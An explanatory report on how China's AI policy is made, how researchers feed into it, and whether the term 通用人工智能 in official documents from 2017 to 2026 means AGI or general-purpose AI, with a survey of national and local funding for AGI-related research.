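# China's national approach to AGI policy and the part played by ethics and legal research

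## Who makes AI policy in China, and how do researchers take part?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and binding rules on particular uses of AI since 2022, and official thinking about AGI has developed within this broader policy. The Communist Party sets the direction, and the central government and its ministries turn it into plans and rules. A fairly small circle of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers supplies much of the detail.

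### The institutions

The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen leaders, is at the top of the system. It contains a smaller Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, the general secretary. These leaders state priorities but do not draft AI rules, and the Party publishes summaries of their meetings for officials everywhere to work from. Some leaders hold posts in both the Party and the government. When Ding Xuexiang discussed AI governance with a Tsinghua University advisory board on 13 October 2026, Xinhua, the state news agency, identified him as both vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee (*Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026).

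The State Council, the central government's cabinet, can issue plans, opinions and administrative regulations on its own authority. A law has to pass the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, or more often its Standing Committee, which meets between the yearly full sessions. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes the State Council's AI policies as "wish lists" that announce goals and political will but leave the ministries wide freedom to choose the measures.

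Among the ministries, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has done most of the rule-writing. It started with online content and later moved on to algorithms and generative AI. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2023) identifies three rules as the most consequential, on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023, then still a draft). The CAC led the drafting of all three. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial and commercial uses of AI, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning ministry, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) covers research and led the early work on AI ethics. The police ministry and the market regulator co-sign rules that affect their fields. Committees set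 technical standards, and the most important one here is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Provinces and cities carry out national policy and add their own schemes. In 17 national AI pilot zones, companies and institutes may sidestep certain rules.

The balance of influence among these bodies shifts over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) names MOST as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, when the state wanted fast growth and regulated little, and the CAC from 2020 to late 2022, when the Party was disciplining the country's technology companies. The NDRC rose after ChatGPT's release and the weakening of the economy. It signed the final generative AI rule of July 2023 second, after the CAC and before five other agencies, and the order of signatures is one of the few public signs of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. The paper leaves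 open which agency is key from early 2025. A few months earlier, Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected slow growth to favour MOST and MIIT, which lean towards lighter rules than the CAC does.

### The documents and their force

A Chinese policy document's political authority can differ from its legal authority. A Politburo summary has no legal force, but no ministry will write a rule that contradicts it. Company lawyers usually have to read the departmental rules, even though these rank low in the legal order. The table starts with political direction, followed by binding law and then advice.

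| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo summary | Party leadership, through Xinhua | Political direction for all officials | Summary of the study session on AI, April 2025 |
| Five-year plan | The Party proposes, the NPC approves | National priorities and targets | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–30 |
| State Council opinions | State Council | Instructions to ministries and local governments | Opinions on "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy, August 2025 |
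| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; ranks above all regulations and rules | Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; ranks below a law | Network data security regulations, in force since January 2025, with an article on training data for generative AI |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | Binding; ranks below an administrative regulation | Interim Measures for generative AI services, July 2023 |
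| Standard | TC260 and other committees | Mostly voluntary | Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services |
| Ethics norm | Expert committee under MOST | Advisory | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, September 2021 |

The law and the administrative regulation, the two general instruments in the middle of the table, address AI only briefly. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, a January 2026 article from the state outlet People's Daily Online, lists what the revised Cybersecurity Law added: support for basic AI research, better ethics rules, more risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. Most rules written specifically for AI are departmental rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that these often take their penalties from higher-level laws, namely the Cybersecurity Law and the two data laws of 2021.

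Voluntary standards matter more than their rank suggests. The 2023 generative AI rule is short and in places vague. According to Singer and Sheehan, TC260's requirements gave developers a clearer idea of what compliance would involve. Lower-ranking bodies also reuse wording from higher ones. An anonymous essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites the example of blockchain, on which MIIT's 2021 guiding opinions quoted remarks from a 2019 Politburo study session.

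### Safety and security in one word

Nearly all of these documents contain the word 安全 (*anquan*), which has no single English equivalent. It covers both safety, meaning that a system causes no accidents, and security, meaning that nobody attacks the system or uses it against the state, so translators have to choose between them. Xi used the same Chinese phrase in 2018 and 2025 when he asked for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the earlier official report has "secure, reliable, and controllable". *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the later report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "safety, reliability, and controllability". A reader with only the English might wrongly conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety.

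The word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and both senses can appear within a few lines. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for AI that is 安全可控 and always under human control, and in the same paragraph objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security (国家安全) to cover AI (Xi, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, 2026). The official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), translates 安全可控 as "secure and controllable", though "safe" would have worked at least as well as "secure".

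Singer and Sheehan write that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant controlling content. So an official who promises more 安全 ("safety" or "security") may mean stopping chatbots from discussing Tiananmen, protecting databases from theft, or keeping models under their operators' control. The context often makes clear which is meant, but not always.

### How research reaches officials

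The most visible channel is the Politburo study session, held roughly every six weeks, where an expert usually lectures and Xi then speaks. Two sessions have dealt with AI. The lecturer on 31 October 2018 was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who also sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 national plan, according to DigiChina's translation of the official report. On 25 April 2025 it was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who is named in both CSET's translation and the Party's own register of sessions, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*. The register also lists Shi Jianzhong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, who lectured on the governance of online content in November 2025, and Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, who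 lectured on future industries in January 2026.

The cabinet and the legislature hold their own lectures. Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council study session on AI Plus on 11 February 2026, where the speaker was Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用* (黃, 2026). Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences lectured the NPC Standing Committee on AI's development and social impact, and the full text is in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan).

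A professor is unlikely to change the leaders' minds in one afternoon's lecture. According to an anonymous ChinaTalk essay, Party staff choose the expert and work on the text with him; one lecturer in 2013 described more than three months' preparation, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The essay's anonymity calls for some caution, but its account fits what the scholar Yiyi Lu wrote in 2007, quoted by DigiChina, that the sessions also send signals to lower officials and build consensus at the top. An invitation is therefore decent evidence that the leadership trusts the expert. By the time Zheng gave the second lecture, Gao had co-written a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI, and Zheng had himself called AI a double-edged sword.

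Expert committees are more closely involved in drafting policy. MOST set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019. Its members included researchers from CAICT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, as well as officials, and it issued the governance principles of 2019 and the ethical norms of 2021. A newer committee on AI security, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek place under the CAC, was founded in October 2023. Its founders included the national computer emergency response centre, two AI laboratories, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, and by 2025 it had members from 58 organisations.

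State think tanks do much of the analysis that ministries lack the staff for. CAICT belongs to MIIT's system but has worked closely with the CAC, which shows that experts can work across ministerial boundaries. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's main academy for social science and law, contributes legal scholars such as Zhou Hui and has produced a draft AI law that has no official force. Sheehan singles out two university groups or scholars: Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan and Liang Zheng work, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law. Ministries commission reports (课题, *keti*) from such experts. Advice can also go up through the *pishi* (批示) system, in which a leader's written comment on a report obliges the responsible ministry to respond.

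Researchers can also take part through public consultation, because the CAC normally publishes draft rules and invites comments. It did so in late 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The generative AI rule is the clearest case of a draft changing after consultation. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text, issued three months later, included much of the softer wording the experts had suggested.

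Companies also have less public ways to influence policy. The large ones run research arms that publish on policy, and their employees sit on standards committees. Qiao-Franco and van Beek name SenseTime, Tencent, Ant, Xiaomi and iFlytek among the firms with employees on the body responsible for information security standards. Tencent's best-known success came while regulators were worrying about deepfakes. It promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral technical term, and that became the name of the 2022 regulation.

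### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan describes how these channels fit together as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The rule on recommendation algorithms is a good example of how a policy moves through it.

An idea for regulation usually starts in what he calls real-world roots: a new technology, a new business model, or a shift in the economy. In this case, it started with the success of ByteDance's news apps, in which an algorithm decided what each user read. The next layer is the outlook of Xi and the Party, which determines whether they see a change as a problem, and what kind of problem. In 2017 the Party saw the apps as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. On this account, Xi himself sets the general direction and acts as the final backstop, and officials fill in the rest.

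In the next layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about remedies within political limits. Here the algorithm rule gained provisions unrelated to news. Academics and journalists had documented how delivery platforms pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, and the final rule included protections for workers under algorithmic management. In the last layer, the Party and state bureaucracies compete over the text. The CAC took its concerns to the Party's Central Committee, drafted the rule with help from experts attached to other ministries, and issued it in December 2021 with MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator as co-signatories.

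Sheehan finds that rules move back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in order, with most of the activity in the world of ideas and the bureaucracy. A later paper in his series, from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), traces the deepfake rule in the same way. Face-swap videos alarmed the public, and between 2017 and 2020 regulators took stopgap measures while asking policy analysts and technical bodies close to government to explore the options.

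To support his funnel model, Sheehan breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each back through state media, Party documents and scholarship to see who used it first. He also draws on conversations with Chinese participants. This careful method produces checkable claims, such as the origin of "algorithmic recommendation" in the 2017 campaign against ByteDance. But it covers only three rules, all issued by the CAC and centred on controlling information. Sheehan leaves out documents that promote the AI industry, so applying the model to industrial policy or to decisions about AGI would need separate evidence. The model was also meant to help predict policy, with mixed results. Sheehan thought a draft of a national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but the government put the law off.

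Sheehan's view that Xi had not managed AI rules personally rests largely on two observations: state media had not described Xi as directing them, and the texts lacked the uncompromising style of Xi's known interventions. The inference was reasonable in July 2023, but Xi has since chaired a Politburo session on AI and given a keynote speech on its governance, so applying it to any later period requires new evidence. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also conclude that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene in the specifics, but they cite Sheehan on the Party's role, so their agreement is not fully independent.

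### The limits of the evidence

China does not publish the internal deliberations that would show who persuaded whom. Even for the 2025 Politburo session, the most extensive public account is a Xinhua report, as DigiChina's *Forum* on the event points out. The report summarizes Xi's remarks but has only one sentence on Zheng's lecture and leaves out what Zheng proposed. Outside observers have to infer influence from texts and timing, and those inferences can be wrong in several ways.

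Xi said that AI could be an "international public good". Xue Lan had earlier been lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and it is plausible, according to the ChinaTalk essay, that Xi's phrase came from there. But the essay also notes that Xue was writing about protection from shared dangers, while Xi meant the benefits of spreading AI to other countries. Similar wording therefore doesn't prove that the leadership adopted an expert's idea. Even where the ideas match, the leadership may have picked the expert because he already agreed with it.

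The 2023 generative AI rule is stronger evidence of researchers' influence, because the final text moved towards published criticisms of the draft. But the economy was weak and the leadership badly wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI, so the CAC might have softened the draft without any articles from law professors, although that would make the specific wording of the changes harder to explain.

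The surviving evidence is also biased toward scholars, because they publish under their own names and dates. A company's private call to a regulator, or a bargain between two ministries over a clause, leaves little evidence. Tracing a provision back to its source therefore tends to lead to a scholar, which probably gives academics somewhat more credit than they earned. How much more cannot be worked out from the public record.

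## What do China's official documents say about AGI?

China's national documents contain very little about AGI: a phrase in the 2017 AI plan, one sentence in a Politburo summary of April 2023, and two short entries in the five-year plan of March 2026. Analysts have based large claims on these few words because so little else is public.

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and translators render the first two, 通用, as either "general" or "general-purpose". The term means AGI if 通用 is translated as "general", but with "general-purpose" it can mean any system that has many uses, and companies have sold such systems for years.

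### Where the term comes from

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET, described the origins of "AGI" and its Chinese equivalent in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. Ben Goertzel, an advocate of AGI who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s. His colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese term, which literally means "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue the acronym GAI.

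So the Chinese term began as a name for AGI. Wang used it in that sense, but Party staff and ministry officials may have meant something else by it since.

### The term in the national texts

The State Council completed its New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an American research institute's article on the period up to autumn 2025, quotes the phrase in which the plan mentions AGI, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase refers to theoretical work, which a research council could fund for decades without anyone trying to build AGI.

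The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020, China was to keep pace with the leading countries. By 2025, it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, and AI "with autonomous learning ability" was to be producing leading research results. By 2030, it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. AGI does not appear in any of the three steps. If the drafters had regarded it as the plan's ultimate goal, they would presumably have included it in the last one.

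DigiChina's English translation can mislead a reader who is looking for AGI. Its opening pages describe "human-like intelligence" as poised to advance, but the Chinese term, 类脑智能, means intelligence modelled on the brain and doesn't imply matching human abilities.

The Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 in late April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. In its summary, it called on officials to take the development of this technology seriously, foster an ecosystem for innovation, and take equal care to prevent risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first Politburo summary to promote such systems; the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it had rarely mentioned them. Within weeks, the Beijing city government issued measures with the term in their title.

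At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势), in Jamestown's translation. Jamestown treats the session as the culmination of seven years of policy and as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Its article quotes the official report at some length but never quotes the term 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") from it. Jamestown instead bases its case on the phrase 新一代人工智能 ("new generation AI"), which it says has included AGI in Party usage since 2017.

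A single phrase about mathematical theory is weak evidence that China's leaders were endorsing AGI again in 2025. The Politburo had already used the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) in print in 2023, so the leaders could have used it again if they had wanted to endorse AGI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few months before the session, and Jamestown may well be right that the leaders had R1 in mind, but the wording does not show that they were thinking of AGI.

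The term returned in March 2026, in the final text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). It appears in chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, in a sentence that first encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents (which carry out tasks on a user's behalf), embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. The sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore development paths for 通用人工智能".

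The clause gives no definition, deadline or budget, and it makes no agency responsible. The planners set specific targets elsewhere, including 500,000 new 5G-A base stations and about 110 gigawatts of working nuclear capacity. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan of 2021, so the brevity on AGI does not reflect a lack of interest in AI.

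The plan's other entry on general intelligence has had less attention. A box of frontier science projects includes, under brain science, 构建类脑通用智能系统. EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, translates this as "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" in its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore". The AI entry in the same box covers chips, software, model architecture, algorithms and security, but not general intelligence. The plan's most concrete promise about general intelligence is therefore listed under brain science, at the end of a list that is mostly about brain function and brain disease. The entry gives no indication of scale, so a fairly modest research machine might satisfy it.

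The premier presents a Government Work Report to the NPC each March. The 2026 report does not mention AGI, according to Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum. She infers that officials see AGI as something to explore over several years and not urgent enough for a one-year programme. This is plausible because the report concentrates on the year's tasks, but her inference rests only on the omission.

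### "General" or "general-purpose"?

Hannas and Chang argue that the Chinese term means the same thing as "AGI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They told Kuo that "both sides are talking the same endgame."

Costigan disagrees. She translates the term in the five-year plan as "general-purpose" AI and takes "general" to describe what people can use a system for. She writes that American definitions usually emphasise human-like intelligence. Yet in the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society summarises the same clause using "artificial general intelligence", without explaining the choice. EUCLERA uses "general AI". Heide lists AGI, "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as translations in use and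 says the choice depends on context.

Hannas and Chang have broader evidence, but it may not apply to the documents in dispute. In the interview, they do not separate engineers' papers from central government texts. An engineer who adds "AGI" in brackets makes the meaning clear, but the Politburo's sentence and the five-year plan's clause include no such clarification.

The plan gives Costigan some support. Its frontier science box calls for 通用量子计算机, which EUCLERA translates as "universal quantum computers", and chapter 12 mentions 通用大模型, "general-purpose large language models". In both cases 通用 describes a machine that is not restricted to one kind of task, and when applied to a quantum computer it clearly doesn't imply human-like intelligence.

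Her contrast with English is weaker. A contributor to the online forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that "general" in "artificial general intelligence" does not mean "human-like" either. The two ideas can also merge in Chinese scholarship. In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lu Chuanying (2026), who works on cyberspace governance at a Shanghai institute for international studies, writes in English and uses "AGI" throughout. He describes the usual concept as a "general-purpose intelligent system" that can learn, reason and adapt across domains. For him, at least, choosing between the two translations would not change much.

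The nearest thing to an official definition comes from the *Economic Daily*, a state-run newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, though its definition does not bind any ministry. Heide reports that the paper quoted the Politburo's 2023 sentence and defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Universality fits either translation, but autonomy and creativity go beyond what most people would expect of a general-purpose tool, which favours translating the term as AGI. The definition does not compare the system with human ability or set a threshold, so a company could claim that a good chatbot meets it.

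The term may also have meant slightly different things in different years. In spring 2023, the pressing matter for officials was large language models. Heide's summary of the Beijing city documents that followed the Politburo meeting is mostly about computing power and training data for these models. The officials who had to act on the Politburo's sentence evidently took it to include technology that already existed.

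### The 2026 clause in two translations

The clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 combines 探索 (explore), 通用人工智能 (the disputed term), 发展 (development) and 路径 (path or paths). EUCLERA translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", adding "actively" and "towards". "Towards" presents general AI as a destination, whereas the Chinese text could equally describe how a field ought to develop.

| | Read as AGI | Read as general-purpose AI |
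|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Explore ways to develop artificial general intelligence | Explore ways to develop general-purpose AI |
| What researchers look for | A system that matches people across most mental work | More capable systems with many uses |
| Is there one already? | Disputed | Yes |
| Work the clause would justify | Research on several rival approaches, some far from any market | Improvements to existing models and their successors |
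| What could count as success by 2030 | Better knowledge of which approach works | More capable models in wider use |

If the clause means AGI, it would commit the state to supporting research with no guaranteed result. A ministry could fund brain-inspired computing or robots that learn by acting, and justify the spending even if neither produced anything useful by 2030. If the clause means general-purpose AI, it is close to ordinary industrial policy, and a ministry could report success simply because Chinese models had improved.

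The plan's next sentence favours the AGI reading. It calls for developing 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) alongside industry-specific models, and for companies to use them. If 通用人工智能 in the preceding clause also meant general-purpose AI in the everyday sense, the planners would have called for exploring something and then, one sentence later, for deploying it. The passage makes better sense if the term means something further off. This is not conclusive, because "general-purpose AI" could also cover agents and robots that go well beyond today's language models, and the planners had just listed both.

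Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023 support the same reading. They contain the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径, which Jamestown translates as "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the national clause of 2026 is nearly identical. The new paths in the Beijing document were embodied and brain-inspired systems, and Heide describes that part of the city's programme as research on alternative paradigms. The city was looking for ways to reach AGI, which large language models might not achieve on their own. Nobody has shown that the national planners copied the phrase, but if they did, they probably kept some of its meaning.

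Under either translation, the main verb, 探索 ("explore"), is weak. The planners also use it for introducing spring and autumn holidays in schools. For very large computing clusters they chose 论证, which commits the state to a feasibility study, and for a fault-tolerant quantum computer they chose 研制 ("develop"). Even if the disputed phrase means AGI, "explore" permits and encourages work on it without promising that anyone will build it.

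### Which document named AGI first?

Jamestown dates the AGI ambition to the 2017 plan, which it says established "generalizable intelligence as a core research target and policy horizon". Jamestown is right that the plan uses the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). But its other main quotation from the plan, on AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), is weak evidence of that ambition. In machine learning, generalization means performing well on data that a model did not see in training, and researchers want it from a system that reads X-rays as much as from AGI. The article also contradicts itself by quoting 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan and later saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name.

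Jamestown's reading of later documents has a similar problem. It says AGI entered national industrial strategy at an industry ministry meeting in June 2025, but the phrase it quotes is 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which the five-year plan distinguishes from 通用人工智能 (AGI). It also describes the targets in the AI Plus opinions of August 2025 as "AGI-linked", its own label.

CSET's report *China's Advanced AI Research* finds ambition in another phrase from the 2017 plan, in which the State Council said it wanted a "first mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. The report takes this to imply an ever-widening lead, since AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. Such a lead is possible, but the surrounding sentences of the plan are about innovation and international competition, and the ordinary business meaning of the phrase fits that context well.

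The consultancy Trivium China dates the first mention almost nine years later. Its *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan "the first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. The note is dated 6 March, when NPC delegates had only a draft. The final text was due at the close of the session on 11 March, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The final text also contains the clause, so the note's early date doesn't undermine Trivium's claim.

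The 2017 plan mentions AGI. It is a consequential document: the State Council issued it, it set goals up to 2030, and it is the founding document of Chinese AI policy. Trivium could reply that the term meant general-purpose AI in 2017, but it would then have to explain why the same six characters mean AGI in 2026. It could also argue that a phrase about theory does not count. That is a fair point about whether the plan aims for AGI, but the plan still mentions it.

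A narrower claim, that the 15th is the first five-year plan to contain the term, is easier to defend, and nobody in the dispute has pointed to an earlier one. A contributor to the forum thread argues that this matters more than the 2017 mention, because five-year plans usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders and so commit resources. The contributor offers no evidence that the plans affect promotions. Even if they generally do, it would be hard to judge a provincial leader on a clause that contains nothing to measure.

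Lu wrote on the website China-US Focus on 12 June 2026 that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". But the five-year plan, published three months earlier, uses the term 通用人工智能, so Lu could be right about the concept only if that term means general-purpose AI in every official text. He discusses Chinese documents from the 2017 plan to a January 2026 opinion on AI in manufacturing but does not mention the five-year plan, so he may have written the passage before it came out. He also applies a looser test to the United States, where he counts an order on data centres as part of a strategy for AGI.

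A weaker version of Lu's claim fits the texts. The 2017 plan, the Politburo's 2023 sentence and the 2026 clause all contain the term AGI, but none defines it or sets a date for it.

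## Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

The Chinese state funds AGI research, but no public record up to November 2026 shows a national programme to build AGI with a budget, a deadline and an agency in charge. Most of the traceable public money goes to computing centres, companies and the use of existing models. Local governments have applied the term 通用人工智能 (AGI, or general-purpose AI) to many schemes, and how they spend the money for these schemes is better evidence of their aims than the term.

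### Beijing's measures of 2023

The Beijing city government acted first, issuing 21 measures on 23 May 2023 to promote 通用人工智能, a few weeks after the Politburo's sentence on the subject. The official English version of the measures uses "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" for the term (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023).

Computing power came first on the list, and the city called the need for it "urgent" (紧迫). Heide explains that officials planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to pool and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for the city's large-model teams. They also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A similar data partnership started with nine members, and the city wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for the models. Heide also found that the city was interested in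 "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), research on getting a model to do what people intend. Western companies that are trying to build AGI work on the same problem, so the drafters had evidently been following them. The city's shorter English version omits the topic.

Only one of the 21 measures is about finding new paths to AGI. Six are about using the technology in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management. In the English version, banks are to use "AGI technologies" for customer support. No bank could have bought a system with human-level abilities in 2023, so in these passages the city was using "AGI" to mean large language models.

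The measures were also part of a wider city plan with a commercial target. The Beijing Municipal Government's explanatory note on the draft, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, gives the target as 300 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025. The city then issued an AI Plus plan for 2024 and 2025 that built on the 2023 measures. CSET's translation of that plan, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), describes the 2023 measures as being for "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", whereas the city itself had used "AGI" in English.

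### BIGAI and the embodied route

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest case of a public body that pursues AGI for its own sake. Jamestown reports that the city government, MOST and the education ministry back it, and that it partners with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), a computer vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in September 2020 to set up BIGAI. According to BIGAI's July 2026 brochure, he started AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua in 2021, and BIGAI and Peking University founded a state key laboratory for general AI in 2023, which he also directs. Because the laboratory has national status, Zhu's support extends beyond the city.

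Zhu believes that genuine AGI requires embodiment (具身). A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge fixed collection. Zhu's agents have built-in values that give them a reason to explore a real or simulated environment, and they learn from the results of their actions. His slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据，大任务). In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong (通通), an agent in the form of a little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent. The city mentioned Tong Tong in its work report that year, which shows political favour but not how well the agent performs.

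Zhu's ideas are getting a bigger trial in Wuhan, an inland city that *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes as China's test bed for AGI. Two projects share a development zone there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administrators announced a "general AI platform" to supply local industry with AI. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which simulated people interact. By 2025 its developers said it contained millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test the long-term effects of a decision before making it.

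Hannas and colleagues argue that both projects are meant to grow into AGI as they learn from the activity of a whole city, and the developers describe this as their goal. But the uses that Zhu listed in October 2024, such as monitoring population flows and giving early warnings, would appeal to a city government with no interest in AGI. The AI computing centre behind the platform reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, as a regional business service would. Hannas and colleagues also infer an intention to roll out AGI nationally from an institute's motto about being "based in Wuhan" and "serving the whole country", but almost any ambitious provincial institute could have chosen that motto.

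The paper also cites better evidence, a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder. The guide lists realistic simulations with many agents among its topics for AGI research. So at least one central body funds work of this kind under the heading of AGI, though Hannas and colleagues do not give the sum.

### What other local governments pay for

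In October 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）》的通知* (2023) promised support for the basic theory of general AI and for new model architectures, and offered model developers a subsidy of up to 10% on rented computing power. In April 2025, the city's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals for basic research on "general AI large models". The call, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), listed ambitious topics, including robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep improving on their own. The grants for those two topics were 500,000 yuan each (about $70,000) for one year, which would pay for a small academic team but cover little of the cost of training a frontier model.

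Anhui province aimed higher in its three-year plan of October 2023, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), pledging to be among the first to enter "the era of general AI" by 2025. Its targets included a model with around 100 billion parameters and a national lead in language, reasoning, coding and conversation. ChatGPT could already do all four to some degree, so Anhui was mainly aiming for good chatbots. The plan also had a separate item on other paths to general AI, such as embodied and brain-inspired systems.

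In August 2025 Anhui province issued a second version of its general AI policies, offering to cover 20% of the investment in outstanding applications, up to 1 million yuan each (Anhui Provincial People's Government, *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation*, 2025). *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官* (Hong, 2025) reports that the province had paid out 308 million yuan under the two versions by December 2025.

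Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, took a different approach in an April 2025 draft plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）*. City officials proposed to back leading companies on several lines of frontier research at once and to share the cost of failed experiments. They wanted investment funds worth more than 100 billion yuan for the AI industry by the end of that year. Hangzhou's programme comes closest of all the local programmes to paying for frontier models, and it lets the companies choose what to research.

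The national research budget is more modest. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs a "New Generation AI" project to carry out the 2017 plan. It set aside 560 million yuan in its call for proposals *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南* (2020) and 472 million in its call for 2022. Both calls predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to spending since then.

| Programme | Date | Sum | What it pays for |
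|---|---|---|---|
| MOST's New Generation AI project | 2020 call | 560 million yuan | 22 research tasks, from basic theory to chips and applications |
| The same project | 2022 call | 472 million yuan | 16 tasks, including 40 million yuan for young scientists working on basic theory |
| Anhui's AI industry fund | Planned in 2023 | At least 20 billion yuan | Investment in companies |
| Anhui's general AI policies | Paid by December 2025 | 308 million yuan | Support under two rounds of policy |
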